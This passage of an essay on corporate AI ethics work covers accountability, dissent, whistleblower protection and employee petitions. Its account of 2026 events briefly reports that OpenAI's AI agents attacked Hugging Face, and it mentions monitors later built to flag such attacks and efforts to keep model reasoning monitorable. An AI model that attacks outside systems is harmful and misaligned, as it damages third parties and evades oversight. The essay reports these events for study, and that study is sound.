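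Companies can easily scapegoat an ethics owner who has no power. Metcalf and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a worker who takes the blame when an institution fails. Dave, a participant in Ali's study, had started his company's AI ethics work and left partly because of this risk. If a serious problem came up near a launch, he would have to tell the team to "pull the plug", and he felt he had no protection. He thought companies put this pressure on people who were often too junior for such decisions. The "ethics entrepreneurs" in the study bear this kind of risk personally, and the burden tends to be heavier for people from marginalised groups.

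A single owner can also become a bottleneck. If one lawyer with forty projects must approve every new data source, teams will wait weeks or bypass her. The work may also stop when the owner leaves. An interviewee in the trafficking study described tools that organisations abandoned after staff moved on, while another tool survived a change of institution because a partner organisation took responsibility for it.

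Finally, appointing an owner may make everyone else less careful. Around the turn of the century, many banks appointed chief risk officers in response to new rules meant to control their risk-taking. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reports that the banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, then rose sharply. One explanation it offers is that the risk officers wanted the highest return for a given level of risk and saw derivatives as a way to get it. Pernell also suggests, in an account from the University of Toronto, that other managers had less reason to police themselves because the appointment signalled that somebody else was handling risk. An ethics owner would probably not share the risk officers' focus on returns, but the lender's product manager could easily become less careful once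 an owner was appointed.

### The case for shared ownership, and against

The alternative is to make every team responsible for the ethical side of its own work. Some of the organisations in Rakova's study had begun to share accountability among teams throughout a product's life. This puts the duty on people who know the details, and it doesn't depend on one employee staying in the job. The product manager would also find it harder to treat the neighbourhood score as the ethics department's problem.

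The main objection is that shared duties don't get done. *No One to Blame* (2026) classifies the conditions that make accountability for AI impossible. One is that several roles, teams or levels share responsibility, so that no single person is answerable. The go-live check with nine supposed owners fits this description.

Sharing responsibility for the neighbourhood test among several teams can make the test less likely to happen. Suppose a single owner would run it 90% of the time. If any of six teams may run it, each may assume that another will. If each team then runs it only 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. If each team is instead responsible for a different step, such as supplying the data or checking the result, and completes that step 90% of the time, the chance that all six steps get done is 0.9^6, or about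 53%.

These numbers are invented, and teams that remind one another would do better. They suggest that the lender should divide the work between teams but give each task to one person, and have somebody senior answer for the decision as a whole:

| For what | Who answers | To whom | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the lawyers about each new data source | Product manager | Head of compliance | The project goes back to its approval gate |
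| Running the neighbourhood test before each release | A named data scientist, with a deputy | Head of data science | The release waits |
| Using the model despite a known disparity | Head of lending | Chief executive | She explains the decision to the board and can lose her bonus |

The data scientist answers for running the test, and the head of lending answers for what the company does with the result. If the data scientist asks for better data and the head of lending refuses to pay for it, that refusal is recorded too, which makes it harder to blame the data scientist later. *What's my role?* (2024), on responsibility for safety-critical AI, cites a proposal to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies and add further bodies for oversight. Similarly, the person who runs the test should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

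Accountability is weakest at the top, because the chief executive may not want to question the head of lending as long as the model makes money. At the property company, an interviewee recalled that an earlier culture-change programme began when a major customer threatened to stop working with the company. Another customer had championed the ethical use of data, but it was worth much less to the company, and the change did not last. Rejected loan applicants are worth even less to a lender than that customer was to the property company.

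## Power, dissent and the risk to the reformer

If the chief executive will not question the head of lending, someone with less power may have to. Suppose the loan model fails its neighbourhood test a week before a release, and the data scientist tells a meeting that the launch should wait. Several people in the room can obstruct her in different ways.

The head of lending has formal authority over the model, so she can hear the objection and launch anyway. The product manager has no authority over the statistics, but he controls the schedule and can agree with the objection while putting off a retest until next quarter. Whoever holds the budget can likewise decline to pay for better data. The data scientist's manager can fire her, or give her a poor review and pass her over for promotion.

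The reformer also has some power. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) argues that technology workers have power because they are scarce and valuable. It was published before the large layoffs that began in 2022, and scarce skills give a worker power only if her employer would struggle to replace her. If she alone understands the repayment records, the lender will try hard to keep her. If she is one of thirty people on a team, the lender may need only a few weeks to recruit a replacement.

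The power to decide what counts as a reasonable concern is easy to overlook. Suppose a data scientist presents results about neighbourhoods, and the person chairing the meeting calls the subject "out of scope for today". The discussion moves on without anyone overruling her or disputing her results. If she raises the subject again, her colleagues will think she is wasting their time. Even a formal right to block the launch would be awkward to use, because they would think she was abusing it.

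### What software engineers feel able to do

For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents. The participants included people at non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. The researchers let them name their own ethical concerns, whereas most earlier research had asked about a particular principle such as fairness.

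The engineers' concerns included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. They ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. An engineer can often fix a bug without asking anyone, but few employees can do much about their company's line of business.

Software engineers are better paid and harder to replace than most employees, yet the study found that they often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. Their employers' incentives limited them, as did what the researchers call personal precarity. Engineers had more to lose by objecting if they needed the next pay cheque, had an insecure job, or depended on an employer for the right to stay in the country.

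Immigration status can make the same risk far more serious for one colleague than for another. In the United States, a person on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. An engineer on this visa who needs 90 days to find another job may have to leave the country even if she has enough savings to cover that time, while a citizen with the same savings could stay and keep looking.

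A company that waits for objections will therefore hear mostly from people who risk little by objecting. If the lender's contractors and visa holders never complain about the loan model, their silence is poor evidence that they think it is fine.

The study relies on what engineers reported, and people with an unresolved concern may have been more willing to take part. It also measures what they felt they could do, which may differ from what would have happened if they had tried. If the engineers overestimated the danger of objecting, managers could reassure them by responding well to a few objections, but if they judged it correctly, reassurance would lead more of them into trouble.

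### What a team can discuss

Widder and two of the same colleagues went on to study conversations within teams. In *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024), they worried that a standard for ethical AI could make some concerns harder to raise. They drew on research into environmental standards, which found that a standard can make the concerns it lists legitimate and tacitly rule out the rest. To counteract this, a company has to deliberately create a "license to critique", the freedom to raise concerns that the standard does not mention.

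Companies rarely let outsiders listen to real ethics discussions, so the researchers had teams play a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* One card describes a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards with a user or an event, such as "blind user" or "locusts", and discuss what might happen. The sixteen players came from four existing teams: two from a multinational technology company, one from a media streaming company, and a group of activists who campaign about policing and prison technology. Each team played for an hour and a half. The researchers then interviewed all but one player separately and asked how the game compared with their usual discussions.

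In the game, the players could talk about subjects they would have avoided at work. One mentioned the exploitation of workers and the surveillance software on company laptops, which she would not have felt comfortable raising with managers in the room. Another found it easier to talk because nothing said in the game would affect next month's pay. A third had wanted to discuss unlikely, dystopian harms but thought they would not seem applicable in her company's formal ethical impact assessment.

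Teams often set ethical concerns aside as out of scope, meaning that they could not or would not deal with them, without disputing that the concerns were valid. One participant described a colleague who raised the climate impact of large language models and got nowhere because the team had instructions to use them. Engineers dismissed some harms as edge cases that would never happen. Discussions also tended to jump to technical fixes, which left little room for asking whether to build the product at all. A company's own ethics tools could narrow the discussion further if, for instance, they covered a system's use of protected demographic data but not the platform's effects on society.

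The lender's reformer has this problem too. Once the scoping form has a question about postcodes, a colleague who thinks the lender should not rank people at all may hear that the form has already dealt with ethics. Ending the form with an open question about whether anyone has a reason not to build the model would make this somewhat less likely.

People's willingness to raise concerns also depended on their colleagues. One woman discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group but raised the loss of jobs to AI only with the few people she knew to be interested. Another, who was not an engineer, said that if an engineer with twenty years' experience seemed wrong, "maybe I'm wrong". A woman whose colleagues found her too negative had started to disagree only on the subjects she felt most strongly about. But members of one team, who worked in ethics evaluation and were expected to raise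 problems, said they did not censor themselves even with their manager present as they played.

Widder and colleagues conclude that a game like this is unlikely to change products. Changing a product requires sacrifices that talking about locusts does not, and the game leaves power over the product with the same people. It may still help employees find colleagues who share their concerns. Nikolas Martelaro, one of the researchers, co-created the game, which makes this modest conclusion more credible. Reports from the Data Ethics Emergency Drill were somewhat more encouraging, perhaps because its emergencies involved the team's own products.

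Sixteen people are too few for general conclusions, as the researchers acknowledge. Many teams they approached were reluctant to give them access, citing the sensitivity of their work. The teams that agreed probably had more freedom to criticise than most.

### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

Dismissal is a more serious risk than being told that a concern is out of scope. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Unlike the lender's data scientist, they were employed partly to change how their company dealt with risk.

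Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI brought in to investigate its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on that investigation. He was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable", so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

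OpenAI first said it had fired the three because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company later told her it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not say what they were.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, they deny being the source of a news report about the monitoring of a new model, and say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its internal policies during the work. They say Korbak tried to follow these policies as they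 stood, while Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

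The letter also proposes reforms. The three asked OpenAI to honour its public promise to give outside safety auditors access much like an employee's, and to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. They also asked the company to reaffirm that employees may raise concerns internally and externally, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

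OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also denied having abandoned its commitment to safety, which the three feared it might do (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

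More details came out later in the month. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and any messages that have disappeared can't be used to confirm or disprove this.

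Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter dated 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why sharing it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted the company to continue its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight, although OpenAI later said that pause had ended on 1 October.

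Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers built those monitors after the attack, which gives them an advantage in a replay, but the result does suggest that the two employees had a valid concern and were overruled to keep to the schedule.

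The three researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in November it included METR in its pilot of embedded outside assessments. It is harder to tell whether the dismissals frightened the remaining staff. Many people discussed their doubts about unreleased models with a reporter that month, but only anonymously.

### What is disputed

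Both sides accept that the researchers talked to outside safety groups and that Wang opened an email meant for somebody else. They disagree about whether anyone mishandled confidential information, whether the rules were clear, and what OpenAI's motive was. Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Evidence that dismissed researchers broke a rule would not settle why the company dismissed them. Suppose that 100 researchers at a company work with outside groups, and 20 of them are outspoken critics. The rules are so vague that a thorough search would find violations by 40% of the critics and 40% of the others. If the company searches everyone and dismisses all the violators, it loses 8 critics and 32 others. If it searches only the critics, it loses only the 8 critics. In both cases, the company can truthfully say that everyone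 it dismissed had broken the rules.

These figures are invented, and nothing public shows that OpenAI chose whom to investigate in this way. They show that an outsider would need to know why the company investigated these three and what it did about other employees who had done the same things. OpenAI has not published this, perhaps for good reasons, including the privacy of the people involved. Until it does, nobody outside can say with much confidence which account is right.

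An earlier dismissal at OpenAI led to a similar dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher dismissed in 2024, had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says the company told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. The immediate cause was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers, a practice he describes as normal at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI said that his concerns had not led to his departure. In both cases, two years apart, employees thought they were following ordinary practice when they talked to outsiders. That is a good reason to write the practice down, whichever side was right about the dismissals.

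### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental harm. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed it and how they had decided, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. In December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her.

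Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that the authors had submitted it too late for a proper review. Gebru's colleagues replied that the company had not held other papers to the same deadline. Google also objected to an email to an internal group in which Gebru had criticised the company's diversity efforts.

Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Her supporters attributed the dismissal to her criticism of Google, and the OpenAI case involved a similar disagreement. Google may have been right about the documents, but Mitchell would probably not have searched her email if the company had handled Gebru's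 departure differently.

When Gebru asked about the reviewers, she was requesting a fairer procedure. After she had left, Google also dismissed Mitchell, the team's other leader. That same day, it promised to streamline its review of research papers and introduce new procedures for sensitive departures.

### What an employer can reasonably ask

An AI company has a serious reason to control information. Its safety staff know how its unreleased models work and where their defences are weak, and a rival or a foreign intelligence service would want this information. An employee who shares a document with a trusted researcher cannot control where it goes next. Even a careful employee may not realise that a detail is sensitive.

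During an investigation, if the company's contact with an outside auditor also talks to the auditor informally, the company may not know what the auditor has learned or whether the findings are still independent. Managers also need to trust the people who can read their email. If Wang's account is accurate, dismissing her was harsh, but no company could ignore someone who deliberately read an executive's messages.

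Disputes over decisions also have to end. If one person on each of the lender's forty projects can reopen a settled decision every month, the people who approve projects could hear up to 480 appeals a year. Amazon's leadership principles include "disagree and commit", under which people should challenge a decision they think is wrong but support it once it is final. The lender could adopt this principle with an exception for new evidence. When the head of lending rejects an objection, she would write down what result would change her mind. If the data scientist later found that result, she could raise the objection again.

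Finally, the dissenter may be wrong. The data scientist might have tested too few borrowers, or missed a legal reason for using certain data. She probably knows less than the head of lending about how a delay would affect applicants waiting for an answer. People who risk their careers for a belief tend to hold it strongly, but their conviction is not evidence that the belief is true.

These reasons justify confidentiality rules and final decisions, but they do little to justify vague rules. If the lender wants to protect its data, it can specify what employees may share with a consumer group, who has to approve it and how quickly that person must answer. Both the data scientist and the lender would then know when she was breaking a rule. An employee's being wrong doesn't justify retaliation, which would also silence some employees who are right.

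### Legal protection

In nearly all of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason unless a law forbids it. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a public agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal. It would cover the lender's data scientist if she told her manager that the ranking probably broke fair-lending law.

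In 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better whistleblower protection in an open letter, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, but no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. Until that May, departing OpenAI employees also risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

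California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training. These developers may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so an honest mistake does not end the protection. The law also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53. The largest developers must offer an anonymous channel for these reports, send the employee monthly updates and inform their directors every quarter.

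If a case goes to court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. In the example of the 100 researchers, a company that had searched only its critics would struggle to prove this.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who happens to discover a danger may not qualify. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Korbak, Wang and Balesni may well have had qualifying jobs, but METR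 and Redwood Research are not among these recipients.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers far more people, including contractors and former employees. It protects those who report breaches of EU law in fields such as data protection, product safety and consumer protection, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and normally respond within three months. An employee can go directly to the authorities, but can go public only under stricter conditions, such as an imminent danger or a failure to act on an earlier report. If the employer then punishes the employee, it must prove it had another reason.

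The table compares four situations. It is a simplification, and the details in Europe depend on national law.

| What the employee does | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reports inside the lender that the loan model uses personal data illegally | Protected | Protected |
| Warns a superior at a frontier developer of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected by SB 53 if her job is to deal with such risks | Usually not protected as a whistleblower |
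| Gives the same warning to an outside safety group | Not protected by SB 53 | Usually not protected as a whistleblower |
| Proposes a postcode question for the lender's scoping form | Not protected | Not protected as a whistleblower |

The last row describes most of what reformers do. A company can legally have no stop criterion, a weak approval gate and a release test that nobody runs, so an employee who objects has no breach to report. In most EU countries, ordinary employment law would still give her some protection, because it generally requires a valid reason for dismissal. In California, she would depend mainly on her manager's goodwill and on any promises the lender had made in its own policies.

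## How reformers win changes, and whether the changes last

An employee who proposes a better scoping form has little legal protection, so it helps if managers find the proposal easy to accept. Some reformers attach their proposals to work the company already does, or argue that the changes will save money. Others gather enough colleagues to make a refusal awkward, or try to change the laws, standards and contracts their employer must follow.

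### Using work the company already does

Katie Shilton, who studies ethics in technology design, joined a university laboratory in Los Angeles that built phone apps for collecting data about people's movements and habits. In 2013 she published an account of what got its engineers talking about privacy. She uses the term "values levers" for work practices that open a conversation about values and help a team agree to treat those values as design requirements. One lever was having the engineers test the apps on themselves, because people who see their own movements on a map soon want to know who else can see them.

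The lender's data scientist could try this by asking everyone on the team to run their own details through the loan model. If the model still used the neighbourhood stability score, colleagues from areas with many renters would see the problem in their own low rankings, without her having to call a meeting about ethics.

Someone still has to turn these discussions into rules. Shilton was in the laboratory partly to argue for privacy, and a university laboratory has no quarterly revenue to protect. She and Daniel Greene later read online forums where app developers help one another, and found that different kinds of work prompted discussions of privacy on iOS and Android. iOS developers often discussed privacy because Apple might reject their apps. Apple can put that pressure on any company that wants to be in the App Store, whether or not the company employs someone to argue for privacy.

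A reformer can also add an ethical question to a procedure that people already have to follow, which researchers call "piggybacking". *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) mentions fairness checklists that ethics staff add to the traditional privacy review. That review already has a deadline and someone who must sign, so the reformer doesn't have to secure either. But the checklist then depends on how the review is run. If the reviewers are privacy lawyers, they may not recognise an unfair ranking, and if management automates the review, as Meta did, the checklist is automated too.

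In a 2021 study, Richmond Wong found more tactics of this kind among user experience professionals at large American technology companies, whom he interviewed and observed at industry events. They wanted their profession to have a say in decisions about values, other departments to see why values mattered, and the company to change how it worked. Wong calls their tactics "soft resistance". The professionals resisted their companies' priorities, but like many tempered radicals, they did so in terms their companies already accepted, such as the needs of users and the interests of the business.

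Suppose a designer at the lender learns that people find its rejection letter humiliating. She reports this as a "retention problem" because the lender has a budget for retention. The product manager can fairly reply that the lender can't retain rejected applicants, because they aren't customers. If she had called the letter cruel, he would have needed a different answer, but he might not have read her report.

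### The business case, premise by premise

The most ambitious version of this tactic is to argue that ethics is profitable. Reformers usually argue that ethical failures cost the company money and that the new procedure prevents them. The argument also requires that the procedure cost less than the failures it prevents.

Deng and colleagues list four motives companies have for responsible AI work: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and regulation. Each could support the premise that failures are expensive, though some would support it better than others.

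Reformers can most easily persuade engineers to accept a change by showing that it saves work. If the team finds the postcode problem while filling in the scoping form, nobody has to rebuild the model in the week before launch. But faults don't always become harder to fix with time, so the saving may be small.

Appealing to a company's reputation is a less reliable way to win changes than reformers tend to assume. In July 2019, Facebook's shares rose after news broke that it would pay about $5 billion to settle a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission. Investors may have feared something worse, and the company had already set aside $3 billion. Still, a reformer who warned Facebook's managers that a privacy scandal would ruin the company would have been wrong.

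How much customer demand helps reformers depends on who the customer is. A bank buying a model can refuse to sign until it sees a fairness test, but rejected loan applicants have no purchase to withhold. Regulation lets reformers point to a definite penalty, but only for conduct that a law covers and a regulator is likely to notice.

There is much less evidence that a given procedure prevents failures. Hardly anyone has compared products that went through a procedure with similar products that didn't, and prevented scandals leave no record. Even if a test would have caught a past problem, that doesn't show how many future problems it will catch.

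### A harm that is legal and profitable

The argument has a worse problem when the company makes money from the harm. Let p be the yearly chance that a harm becomes a scandal, L what the scandal would cost the company, G what the company earns each year from the harm, r the share of the harm that a procedure removes, and C the procedure's yearly cost. To keep things simple, suppose that removing a share r of the harm lowers both the expected loss and the earnings by that share. The procedure then pays for itself if

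r(pL − G) > C

The lender's chatbot for borrowers in arrears causes two harms. It sometimes gives dangerous advice, which earns the lender nothing. It also never mentions the hardship scheme unless a borrower asks. In this example, no law requires it to, and 1,000 borrowers a year each pay the lender an extra $300 in fees and interest because they haven't heard of the scheme (the figures are invented). A monthly review of conversations could address either harm.

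| | Dangerous advice | Unmentioned hardship scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss from a scandal (pL) | 5% × $3 million = $150,000 | 5% × $2 million = $100,000 |
| Yearly earnings from the harm (G) | $0 | $300,000 |
| Share of the harm removed (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Yearly cost of the review (C) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Yearly result for the lender | +$35,000 | −$140,000 |

The business case supports the review for dangerous advice but not for the hardship scheme. If the review removed all of the second harm instead of half, the lender would lose $240,000 a year. A more effective review costs the lender more, so a manager who considered only money would prefer one that found nothing. This is one way decoupling can arise in a company.

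None of the four motivators helps much here. Adding a sentence to the chatbot is easy, but staff then have to process applications to the scheme. Borrowers who have never heard of the scheme won't complain to a newspaper or demand it as customers, and the lender isn't breaking any law.

Many procedures would not exist without the business case, and a review set up to catch dangerous advice can later be extended to other problems. A reformer would be foolish to turn down a useful review because the chief executive approved it for the wrong reason. But if she has only ever defended the review as a way to save money, she has no argument left when it starts to lose money. Ahlawat's team reached a similar conclusion from interviews. Appeals to regulation and product quality could get product teams to act, but not on a broader range of concerns. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics".

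She could also make a moral argument by showing the head of lending the calculation. Few managers would want to state in a signed document that the lender keeps $300,000 a year from people in trouble because they don't know what to ask for.

### Changing what surrounds the company

Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, begins with an employee who did what ethics training would recommend and was still overruled. Francine, as he calls her, worked on user experience at a large business software company. In 2018 she told him that she and her co-workers had learned that a client seeking help with its software was involved in harming migrant families at borders. Francine and a colleague drafted a letter explaining why helping would violate their values, and her immediate manager was supportive. A chief officer essentially answered "do your job", fearing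 that if they could refuse this client, anyone could stop work over their personal values. The company hired an outside contractor to help the client.

The officer's worry was reasonable, because the letter was based on two employees' beliefs, and a company can't let every employee choose its clients. A client review with written criteria would have addressed this worry by making the decision the company's. Francine's company evidently had no such review, or none she could use.

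Wong argues that designers of ethics tools have focused too much on helping people notice problems, which Francine had already done. He wants researchers to work instead on the "infrastructure" around her, meaning the processes, communities, standards, laws and money that make some actions easy for her and others nearly impossible. Within a company, that could mean redesigning privacy and security reviews so that people can take part and check how reviewers reached a decision. Outside it, the work would include changing technical standards, public policy and investment practices. For example, an investor could refuse to fund any lender that has no stop criterion.

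An industry-wide rule removes the most common excuse for doing nothing, that competitors will go ahead anyway. It can also outlast any one company's management. But the lender's data scientist has much less influence over a standards committee than over her own team's form, and she may wait years for the result. Wong's paper proposes a direction for research and doesn't test whether such changes work, so the best evidence comes from cases where people have tried them.

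### The Pacing the Frontier petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a three-paragraph statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

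The AI workers' statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories and reported that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to check that everyone complied.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the July petition's signatures has 1,134 entries from the day of publication, some of them anonymous. They include 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 within days, according to the blogger Willison. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentioned the petition in September, when another researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

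A petition makes objectors harder to replace, since an employer can replace one fairly easily but would struggle to replace a third of a department. It also shows people who think alike how many of them there are. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Ten data scientists at the lender might each doubt the ranking but assume the other nine are happy with it, until they see all ten names on a petition.

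In this case, though, the employees were hardly pressing their employers. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and that Anthropic had already called in June for a coordinated pause mechanism. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, records that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity, but their anonymity suggests that signing felt risky to some people even when their bosses agreed.

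The petition also asked for no new procedure inside any company, so signing it was not reform in the strict sense. The signers were trying to change the conditions in which their companies compete, much as Wong recommends. A better release criterion at one company can't change those conditions, which Axios compares to a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would prefer that all slow down but loses if it slows down alone.

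A good deal happened in the following months:

- On 5 August, an outside policy group published draft rules for slowing AI development within the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, present these as a response to the petition and describe them as the product of less than a week's work.
- On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).
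- Amodei promised to give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops at Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).
- On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

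Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms fall short of providing tools for slowing down. An incident hotline between the United States and China is the nearest thing to the international effort that the signatories requested. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the hotline and reports that evaluators have started work at Anthropic. He also proposes a law that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He was still proposing it in November, four months after the petition, so the petition's main request remained largely unmet.

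It is hard to say how much of this came from the petition. The petition appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which alarmed governments and executives independently of the petition. The September statements followed the Anthropic researcher's resignation. The petition probably made it easier for executives to make those statements, since more than a thousand of their staff had said the same thing in July. The evaluators are the clearest change inside the companies, but the petition hadn't asked for them.

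### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Eight years earlier, Google employees had taken a more confrontational approach to their company's contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the project and to draft, publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

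The employees won much of this. In June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. A few days later, Pichai published the company's AI Principles, which listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledge was narrower than the one the employees had requested, since Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

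In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. The protest about drones also contributed to the internal reviews that Google set up to apply them. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend money to. After weeks of discussion, Google's reviewers had concluded that the system might perpetuate bias by race and gender.

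Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, just as Francine's employer found someone else to help its client. In 2022 Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 it removed the list of forbidden applications, including the weapons pledge. Two of its executives cited the global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it does not rule out any category of product.

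Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. I think it partly failed, because Google dropped it just as military demand for AI was growing and keeping it was becoming expensive. But I think it also partly succeeded, since six years is a long time in this industry and the company turned down work in the meantime. Its weakness was that management had made the promise and so could withdraw it.

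In February 2026, employees tried again with a petition against the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Lee (2026) reports that 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI had signed it. Google had about 187,000 employees, so roughly one in a thousand had signed, compared with nearly one in twenty in 2018. The comparison is unfair to the later petition, which was still collecting names, but its organisers needed many more signatures before Google would find them as hard to ignore.

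### Do the new procedures change products?

A company can adopt every practice a reformer asks for and still ship the same products. Ahlawat and her co-authors designed their study around this possibility, examining separately how well people working on AI ethics had established new practices and how far they had influenced product decisions. They interviewed 26 engineers, product managers, researchers and others in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies.

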